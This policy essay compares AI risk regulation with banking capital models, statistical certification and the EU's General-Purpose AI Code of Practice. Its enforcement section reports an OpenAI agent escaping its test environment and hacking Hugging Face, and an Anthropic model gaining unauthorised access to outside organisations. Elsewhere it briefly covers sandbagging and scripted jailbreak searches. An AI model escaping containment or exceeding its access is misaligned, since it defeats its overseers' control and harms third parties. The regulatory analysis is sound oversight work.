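Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act already follows this pattern. In his view, the banned practices are the intolerable risks, the high-risk class is the middle band, and the remaining systems carry broadly acceptable risks. He also cites the Act's wording. The Act requires "appropriate" measures, and its preamble says that they should be proportionate and effective and take account of the state of the art. The reference to proportionality suggests that the Act does not require every possible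 safeguard regardless of cost. The reference to the state of the art also means that the standard rises over time. A developer may be able to defend some remaining bias in a hiring tool today, but not once its competitors can remove it cheaply.

The wording doesn't settle the matter, however. The Commission's proposal required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, which the final text changed to "as far as technically feasible". Teichmann treats "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP. Other lawyers consider it stricter, because it makes no allowance for cost, and read the change as a move towards an ordinary cost-benefit test. The legislature also rejected a European Parliament amendment that would have added reasonableness to this part of Article 9. ALARP seems a sensible way to apply the Act, but the extra weight it gives to safety depends on the word "grossly",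 which Article 9 does not contain.

ALARP is easier to apply than the FRONTIER Act's definition. An assessor can consider one safeguard at a time and ask what it costs, how much it helps and whether other developers use it, without having to forecast everything a model will do for the economy. ALARP works less well for harms to rights, because there is no agreed monetary value for an unfair rejection. Teichmann would have the law set a minimum standard for these harms, so that a developer could not defend systematic discrimination by pointing to the cost of removing it.

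The principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable is most dangerous when no good safeguard exists. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk further, a developer can argue that it already meets this standard, however high the risk is. This could realistically happen with frontier models, whose developers do not fully understand how they work. The upper limit on risk is meant to stop such a system from going ahead, so somebody still has to decide where to set that limit.

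### A numerical limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority should set the limit as a number and that developers should prove statistically that they meet it. They borrow the idea from aircraft certification. Their main example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

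1. The regulator publishes the highest failure rate it will accept. With the developer's help, it also defines the conditions in which the limit applies, such as certain amounts of glare, lens damage and sensor noise.
2. The developer takes a random sample of images in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian.
3. It makes many randomly altered copies of each image, within the agreed conditions, and records how confident the network is in its strongest wrong answer.
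4. It uses the spread of these scores to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. The estimate assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which the developer has to check.
5. It averages the estimates, adds a margin for sampling error and so obtains an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the regulator's limit.

The certificate states, at a given level of confidence, that the system fails no more often than the limit under the agreed conditions. It does not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside those agreed. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and the developer must test again after a material update. The design's best feature is that it separates the value judgement from the engineering, because the regulator must set the limit and the developer cannot choose one that its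 product happens to meet.

There is still little evidence that the method works. On small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, where the exact answer can be computed, its estimates were within 1% of that answer. That is precise enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 94% one, but it does not show that the method can tell one failure in a million from one in a billion. The braking example is an illustration, and Levy and Perl leave certifying a real system to future work. They also report that the bell-curve assumption often fails for language models when the alterations are typing errors, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds.

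The sampling margin is a bigger obstacle. For the braking system, they adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which relies on few assumptions and therefore needs a lot of data. If the limit were one failure in a billion images, 99% confidence would require ln(100) / (2 × 10^-18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if the network made no mistakes. At a million images a second, the test would take more than 70,000 years.

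When each test either passes or fails, a simpler calculation applies and the developer needs far fewer tests. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one test fails, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total.

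| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures at that rate with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 every three years or so |

Thirty thousand tests are feasible for software that can run overnight. But a product used a million times a day would still fail a hundred times a day at the limit of 1 in 10,000. That might be fine for a tool that puts CVs into a common format, but it would be terrible for a braking system.

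### Where the calculation breaks down

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the braking system passes 30,000 tests on ordinary roads, but 2% of real driving is in heavy snow, which the tests left out, and there it misses 1 pedestrian in 20. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit it seemed to meet. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer that writes 300 questions and rewords each one a hundred times has 30,000 tests, but it may learn little more from them than from the original 300 if the model tends to treat all versions of a question alike. The developer still has to test different wordings, though. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time.

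Attackers cause a different problem, because they look for inputs that make a model fail. If 1 in 10,000 phrasings gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, an ordinary user will probably never find one. An attacker with a script that tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 50,000 the chance is above 99%. The attacker can then reuse or share that phrasing. A low average failure rate is therefore not very reassuring when the main fear is deliberate misuse, as with biological weapons.

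Some harms are also too rare to sample. To show by the same method that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a developer would need about 30,000 independent years of use without one. In practice, testers measure something earlier, such as whether the model helps a novice through a difficult laboratory step. They can measure that well, but estimating the probability of an epidemic from it takes a separate argument, which contains most of the uncertainty. A regulator could still set a limit on the test result, much as developers do when they write their own risk tiers under the EU's code of practice, but the result is only a warning sign, and presenting the limit as one on deaths would be misleading.

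Numerical limits therefore suit systems that do one narrow task many times in familiar conditions, where nobody is trying to make them fail. For frontier models, such limits are useful for particular safeguards but cannot yet be used to decide whether the overall risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

### Elected bodies or experts

The argument for letting elected bodies set the acceptable level of risk is that this level determines who bears a risk for whose benefit. Voters can remove a legislature that accepts too much risk, or one so cautious that they miss out on useful medicines, but they cannot remove a verifier. Levy and Perl likewise argue that engineers cannot set the level and that developers must not set it for themselves. They want a public debate about acceptable failure rates, after which standards bodies would write the agreed rates into technical standards. For some uses, such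 as emergency triage, the debate would have to start almost from scratch because people used to rely on instinct and never agreed on a failure rate.

One argument for leaving the decision to experts is that the technology changes quickly. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks one of the FRONTIER Act's main strengths is that it keeps today's technical standards out of the statute. He expects such criteria to become badly calibrated or irrelevant as models change, and would rather have licensed specialists make the technical decisions. Legislatures also have a mixed record of setting risk levels. In 1958, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, in any amount. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the ban applied to risks that hardly anyone thought worth regulating, and Congress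 didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996. Experts took decades to develop the aviation limit that Levy and Perl admire, and few passengers could say what it is.

King's argument is persuasive about tests but weaker about the acceptable level of risk. A test for dangerous chemistry knowledge can be out of date within a year, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of death means the same thing whatever kind of model causes it. Congress could set an upper limit on catastrophic risk, or at least state the principle behind one, and leave an agency to turn it into requirements that testers can check. If legislators don't want to vote for a number of tolerable deaths, an agency could propose the figure, publish its reasons and invite comments, and Congress could overrule it.

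Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would make rules for frameworks and assessments after public comment, and would approve each verifier's methods before licensing it. Those rules could set an upper limit on risk and common assumptions about benefits, which would make two verifiers with the same evidence more likely to reach the same answer. The bill as introduced requires neither. Without them, the acceptable level of risk would depend on the separate judgements of verifiers that the developers choose and pay.

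## Regulatory approval of a developer's own assessment method

A regulator can set the acceptable level of risk and let each company measure its own risk by a method the regulator has approved. The company proposes a method, and the regulator tests it and either accepts it or sends it back. The company then uses the approved method to predict the risk of its own products, and the regulator later compares those predictions with what happened. If the predictions were inaccurate, the company can lose its approval.

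This arrangement resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, except that the developer writes a method of measurement instead of a rulebook. The people who know the product still do the technical work, but they can no longer switch to an easier test when a result is unfavorable. Bank regulators have used this approach since the late 1990s, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a version of it for medical software that changes after it goes on sale. California and New York do not require such approval for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would have officials approve the verifiers' methods rather than the developers'.

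### Capital models in banking

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. Capital is expensive, so a bank earns less on a loan if the rules require more capital for it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities turn into law. At first it set capital requirements by fixed category, and its 1988 accord required capital of 8% of the loan for nearly every loan to a company. A solid manufacturer and a struggling airline fell into the same category. Because the airline paid more interest, the rules gave banks a reason to prefer the worse borrower.

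The Committee's 2004 revision, known as Basel II, introduced internal model approval for loans, which let banks with a supervisor's permission use their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. To get permission, a bank needs at least five years of data on defaults and must already have used a similar rating system in its own lending for three years. The second condition is clever because a bank that sets its interest rates and credit limits by its ratings loses money if they are wrong.

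The bank supplies only some of the inputs, and the regulators keep the formula. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) derives it from a target: losses should exceed a bank's capital on average only once in a thousand years. For a loan to a large company, leaving out an adjustment for the length of the loan, the formula is:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

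- K is the required capital as a share of the amount the borrower will owe at default.
- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, which the bank estimates.
- LGD, or loss given default, is the share of that amount the bank would fail to recover. Some banks estimate this too, and for others the regulator sets it.
- R is the correlation, a measure of how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the general economy.
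- N converts a point on the standard bell curve into the probability of a result at or below it, and G does the reverse.
- 0.999 is the confidence level, which represents the once-in-a-thousand-years target.

The regulators also fix the correlation, R. For large companies, R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)) and e is about 2.718. R therefore falls from 24% for the safest borrowers towards 12% for the riskiest, whose failures usually depend more on their own troubles than on a recession.

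The part of the formula beginning with N gives the chance that the borrower defaults in an extremely bad year for the economy. Subtracting PD removes the losses the bank should expect in a normal year and cover from its income and reserves. Suppose a borrower's true default probability is 1%, but the bank reports 0.5%, and the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default.

| | As reported | Correct |
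|---|---|---|
| Default probability in a normal year (PD) | 0.5% | 1% |
| Correlation (R) | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Default probability in the extremely bad year | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Required capital (K) | 4.17% | 5.86% |
| Capital for a €1 million loan | €41,700 | €58,600 |

The figures are exact for a one-year loan, for which the missing adjustment equals 1. Halving the default probability cuts the bank's capital by €16,900, or 29%. The cut is smaller than the error because the bank controls only part of the calculation. The Basel Committee chose such a high confidence level partly to guard against mistakes in banks' estimates. Its current rules also forbid banks to enter a default probability below 0.05% for any borrower other than a government.

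### Checking trading models against daily results

Supervisors can check a bank's trading models much faster than its loan models, because each day's market prices test the previous day's forecast. The bank calculates its value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. Back-testing means counting the days when the bank loses more than this. The rules call these days exceptions. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, a perfectly accurate model should produce two or three exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into zones. The middle zone is officially called amber but is widely known as yellow.

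| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier for the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00, or the supervisor withdraws permission |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why a single pass mark cannot reliably separate accurate models from inaccurate ones. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions through bad luck. A model that produces exceptions on 3% of days, three times as often as it should, has a 12.8% chance of producing four or fewer and appearing accurate. Allowing more exceptions would fail fewer accurate models but pass more inaccurate ones. The supervisor therefore raises the capital requirement and asks the bank for an explanation in the yellow zone, and treats the model as almost certainly faulty only in the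 red zone.

Even so, a year of daily results is weak evidence. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should still ends the year in the green zone 44% of the time. The evidence is this weak even for an event that should happen on 1 day in 100, in a business that records its profits and losses every evening.

The rules include some sensible protections against gaming. Supervisors count exceptions both for the bank's actual results and for the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, and they use the higher count. If the bank cannot produce a figure for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank cannot avoid an exception by losing the data. The rules also apply tests to each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must calculate its capital by the regulators' standardised method, while other desks can keep their models.

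### What German banks did with their models

The best evidence on whether banks estimated their loan risks honestly comes from Germany, which introduced the model-based approach in 2007. Banks moved their loan portfolios to it in stages, so for some years a single bank could have some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans to compare the two. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain from this did more of it. Large banks, which could afford to build the models, benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

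In the European Central Bank working paper version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig report that the default probabilities banks used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The loan in the worked example, with its 29% capital shortfall, is at the bottom of that range. Another early version reports that loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money, although their capital charges were significantly lower. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their staff knew the loans were riskier than the regulatory figures implied.

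Banks can reasonably argue that the deep recession after 2007 may well explain some of the gap. A default probability in the Basel formula is an average for normal business conditions, so more borrowers will default in a recession than the formula assumes, even if every estimate is honest. But the recession doesn't explain why the banks with the most to gain underestimated defaults the most, or why loans that looked safer to the regulator cost borrowers more, so it is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

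The better defence of internal models is that fixed weights also have a poor record. American rules before 2008 gave top-rated mortgage securities one-fifth the weight of an ordinary company loan, and banks bought many of them. The category itself was wrong, so banks had no need to falsify anything. Models that distinguish between borrowers also make safe lending cheaper, as a regulator should want, and give banks a reason to collect good data. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, nevertheless favour simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets whatever their risk. On its own, a leverage ratio would bring back the old problem of the manufacturer and the airline. It makes more sense as a limit on how far the models can reduce capital requirements.

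Supervisors can also re-inspect models they have approved. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of models at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total of their loans and other assets, each scaled for its risk. A determined supervisor can therefore find many of the banks' errors, but this review took five years, and supervisors had already approved the models.

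### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, the bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the standardised method, and the total it uses for its capital requirement cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standardised figure. If the standardised figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital, at 8%, from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. If the models produce €80 billion, the floor has no effect.

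The floor limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to prove that the model is bad. But it does not correct errors in the standardised figures, and once a bank reaches the floor, its own estimates no longer affect its capital requirement. This again gives the bank a reason to choose the riskier of two borrowers in the same standardised class.

The EU has applied the floor since January 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030, with easier treatment of some loans until the end of 2032. The UK's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, with a floor of 60% that rises to 72.5% in 2030.

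The United States plans to restrict banks' own models more tightly than the international standard does for loans, but less tightly for trading. Its largest banks now calculate their capital both with their own models and by a standardised method, and must meet the stricter result, in effect a floor of 100%. In March 2026 the banking agencies proposed to end this double calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would remove the existing model-based approach from the capital rules and keep models only for market risk, with a standardised method as "a credible fallback". Banks would need supervisory approval for those models, and each trading desk's models would have to qualify separately, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). No output floor would apply to them, which departs from the international standard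 and would probably raise questions about fair competition, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

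An approved method can also go wrong when the company changes it. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase introduced a new value-at-risk model for a portfolio of credit derivatives, and the reported risk fell by about half. The portfolio later lost more than $6 billion. The bank found that the model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that an error in one of them understated the risk. EU rules require new permission for any material change to an approved model. This is a sound precaution, but it is slow for a product that changes often.

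A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the device uses machine learning, retraining its software on new data may be such a change. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

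Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts: a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing and testing the changes, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and in combination. The protocol includes where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how users will learn of the update. If a new version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

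The FDA authorised an early example, Caption Guidance, in February 2020. The software guides nurses and other users in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan patients, and cardiologists judged whether the pictures were good enough for a diagnosis. The manufacturer included a change control plan in its application. The FDA then required all devices of this kind to have a detailed protocol for future changes, including test measures and pass marks.

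Suppose a manufacturer of such software wanted to retrain it on scans from a wider range of patients. Its protocol might require a set of test scans kept out of training, and a minimum share of pictures that cardiologists rate as usable. The manufacturer could release a version that reached the minimum to hospitals without a new application. It would need a new application if it wanted the software to diagnose heart failure as well, because that would change the device's purpose.

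The law also prevents a series of small changes from slowly lowering the standard. Manufacturers get many devices onto the American market by showing that each is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. They must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under a plan. There is still little public evidence on how safe devices are after several rounds of such changes, so the argument for these plans rests mainly on their design.

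### What would carry over to frontier AI

Developers of frontier models lack the large number of failures that banks can learn from. A bank with 10,000 similar loans and a reported default probability of 0.5% should see about 50 defaults a year. If it sees 100 in an ordinary year, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, but the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the developer's estimate and 90% under the true figure, so a regulator who saw no catastrophe in that decade would have learned almost nothing about whether the estimate was right. Even five years of data, the minimum for a bank's default estimates, would cover several generations of AI models, and an old model's record is a poor guide to a more capable one.

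Basel II allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. The worst of these losses are enormous but so rare that a bank may have no example of its own. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee concluded that such losses were too hard to model reliably and that some banks had held too little capital against them. Its 2017 reforms ended this use of banks' own models, and the American agencies now propose to base the capital requirement mainly on a bank's volume of business. Catastrophic risk from AI looks much more like operational risk than like the risk in a portfolio of company loans.

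A regulator should therefore not approve a developer's method for calculating the probability of a catastrophe. The German evidence suggests that the estimates would favour the company, and unlike estimates of loan risk, they could not be checked against a run of defaults. Approval could make matters worse by letting a developer present an optimistic guess as an officially accepted figure.

The case for approving narrower methods is stronger, because others can repeat the measurements. For instance, a regulator could approve a developer's procedure for testing whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

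Change control plans would suit this narrower kind of approval. Article 43 of the AI Act already contains a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. If the developer planned a change and included it in the original conformity assessment, the change does not require a new assessment. For a frontier model, a plan could cover updates to a misuse filter, or further training to make the model better at customer service, as long as each new version passed the agreed tests. Removing a safeguard, giving the model control of laboratory equipment or training a much larger model would require a new review.

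The FDA's approach depends on the manufacturer being able to list its changes in advance and on the device keeping the same purpose. A new general-purpose model may acquire abilities that nobody listed, so approving a plan that covered whole generations of models would mean approving unknown abilities. It would be more useful for the approval to lapse whenever a model does much better than its predecessor on any dangerous skill, whether or not the developer expected the improvement.

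A regulator could set a floor for AI by requiring certain protections, such as strong security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), for every model above a given level of computing or capability. The developer's assessment could add to these protections but not remove them. This floor would take a different form from the 72.5% floor for banks because AI has no standardised risk figure to which a percentage could apply. The limit on banks' inputs has a closer equivalent, since a regulator could bar developers from assuming that a filter never fails or that nobody will steal the model, just as a bank cannot enter a default probability below 0.05%.

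Back-testing works for the narrower claims too. Suppose a developer says that its filter misses no more than 1% of attempts to get dangerous instructions. If the regulator's testers made 250 fresh and independent attempts, they could use the Basel zones unchanged, and would have the same trouble spotting a filter that misses 2%. A bank supervisor must wait another year for more data, but the testers could just make more attempts. With 2,500, they would rarely confuse a filter that misses 1% with one that misses 2%. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried, so they would need to keep inventing new ones.

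As a further check, a developer applying for approval could name events that should almost never happen if its assessment is right, such as a model escaping from its test environment. One such event would count as an exception and reopen the approval. This would require honest reporting, and regulators could treat missing logs as a failure, as the Basel rule does with missing data.

Regulators can also compare methods without waiting for outcomes. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison of how 32 large banking groups assessed the same borrowers. The committee found that differences in method alone could move some banks' capital ratios from a benchmark of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. An AI regulator could have every developer assess the same model and see who rated it least dangerous. That developer would not necessarily be wrong, since the others might all be too cautious,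 but the regulator would know whose method to examine first.

The consequence of failure is the hardest thing to copy from banking. A trading desk that loses permission to use its own model can keep trading under the standardised method, at a higher cost, so regulators can realistically threaten to withdraw permission. An AI regulator that rejected a developer's method without a standard one to replace it would have to stop the product or let the developer continue with a method the regulator had just found inadequate. Few officials would stop a product with millions of users over a doubtful test, and developers would know it. A regulator that wants to approve companies' own methods therefore first needs a usable common method, even if it is cruder and stricter than the ones the companies would choose.

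## Codes of practice and technical standards

The EU is trying to establish common methods by having experts and companies help write them. The AI Act sets required results and leaves the methods to separate documents. For example, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but neither explains how. A code of practice describes methods for general-purpose models, and harmonised standards will do so for high-risk systems. Developers must meet the Act's requirements, but following the code or the standards is voluntary.

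*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes this as co-regulation, in which public and private bodies deliberately share the work of drafting and enforcing rules. The EU has long regulated products this way. Its law on toys bans parts small enough to choke on in toys for children under three. The matching standard describes a cylinder a little over 3 cm wide, and any part that fits inside it fails. A toymaker and an inspector who run that test will get the same answer. AI has few such tests so far, so the European code mostly describes how developers should assess their own models.

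### The EU code, step by step

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. Two of its three chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) sets out a process that begins with a framework much like the ones California requires.

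In the framework, the developer describes its tests, its risk tiers and the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The developer must have the framework in place at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving the framework. At least once a year, the developer reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

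Next, the developer identifies the risks. It has no choice about four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic.

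For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the likely attackers, and must guard against a model that performs badly on purpose. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Allowing words is realistic because little is known about the probability of a catastrophe, but companies may use different words for the same level of risk.

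The code gives developers the most freedom in defining their risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Suppose a developer defines its tiers for biological weapons by the share of laboratory problems that novices solve with the model's help. The top tier starts at 60%, and any model in it needs stronger filters and tighter security. With a new model's help, novices solve 55%. The code requires a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements. If the developer has set that margin at ten points, it must treat the model as having reached the top tier. The developer chooses the threshold, the margin and the filters, and must justify these choices, but the code contains no figures to compare them with.

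CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a benefit in making companies define the tiers in advance, because they then can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. That protection is limited because a developer can finish its first framework two weeks before release, when it probably has most of its test results, and can update it later. It must record each change with the reasons and show the AI Office the new version, so it can't move a threshold secretly.

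The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Such a model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The second applies if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer can then proceed without them but must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty.

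The first exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. The second is more worrying, because the developer searches for evaluators and also judges who is qualified. Few organisations can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so failed searches may not be rare.

By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report, of which the public gets at most a summary. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also include the relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples are useful because an official can use them to check whether an answer that the developer scored as a refusal really was one.

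### What the AI Office can reject

The code does not let the AI Office refuse a framework or a report before a model's release, so, as in California, nobody outside the company approves the risk tiers in advance. A developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore find that a developer followed its own framework but still broke the law, because the framework's thresholds were too high or its safeguards too weak. SB 53 has no equivalent. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

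The case would still be hard to win, because the Commission would have no official figure to help it show that the 60% threshold in the example was too high. Its best evidence would probably be other developers' thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) already compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the code's requirement on tiers. Such a comparison can expose a company that is laxer than its rivals, but it won't help if they are all too lax.

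### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list either. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions more than 180 signatories, but they belong to a separate code on transparency about AI-generated content.

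A developer that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties under Article 55 if its model has systemic risk, and must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting them. The Commission has suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code and explain the differences, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

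### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to the news site Euractiv. Its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine.

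These questions closely follow the steps of the code. The AI Office can therefore use the code as a list of things that a competent developer should be able to explain, even without a power of approval.

The Commission then turned to accidents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report.

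In November the Commission asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

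Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. The code is clearer because its signatories promise to assess risks during development too, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own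 declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Their complaint is fair, because test results are of limited use to an office that cannot repeat any of the tests.

### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The Act relies on harmonised standards for hiring tools and other high-risk systems. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards. National standards bodies appoint the experts on the two organisations' joint AI committee, and many of these experts work for companies that the standards will affect. The committee writes a draft, the national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks the result against the law.

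Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The developer of a hiring tool could then answer a question about accuracy by showing that it had followed the standard. Without a standard, it would have to persuade the authority that its own idea of "appropriate" accuracy was right.

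Standards can also determine who checks a system. A company that makes remote face-recognition software can assess its own conformity if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. If it has not, or if the standards do not exist, an outside body must do the assessment.

The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) still described them as unfinished and at risk of further delay. The committee needs broad agreement among people from many countries and industries, and the Act calls for the standards to cover fundamental rights, an area where product engineers have little experience.

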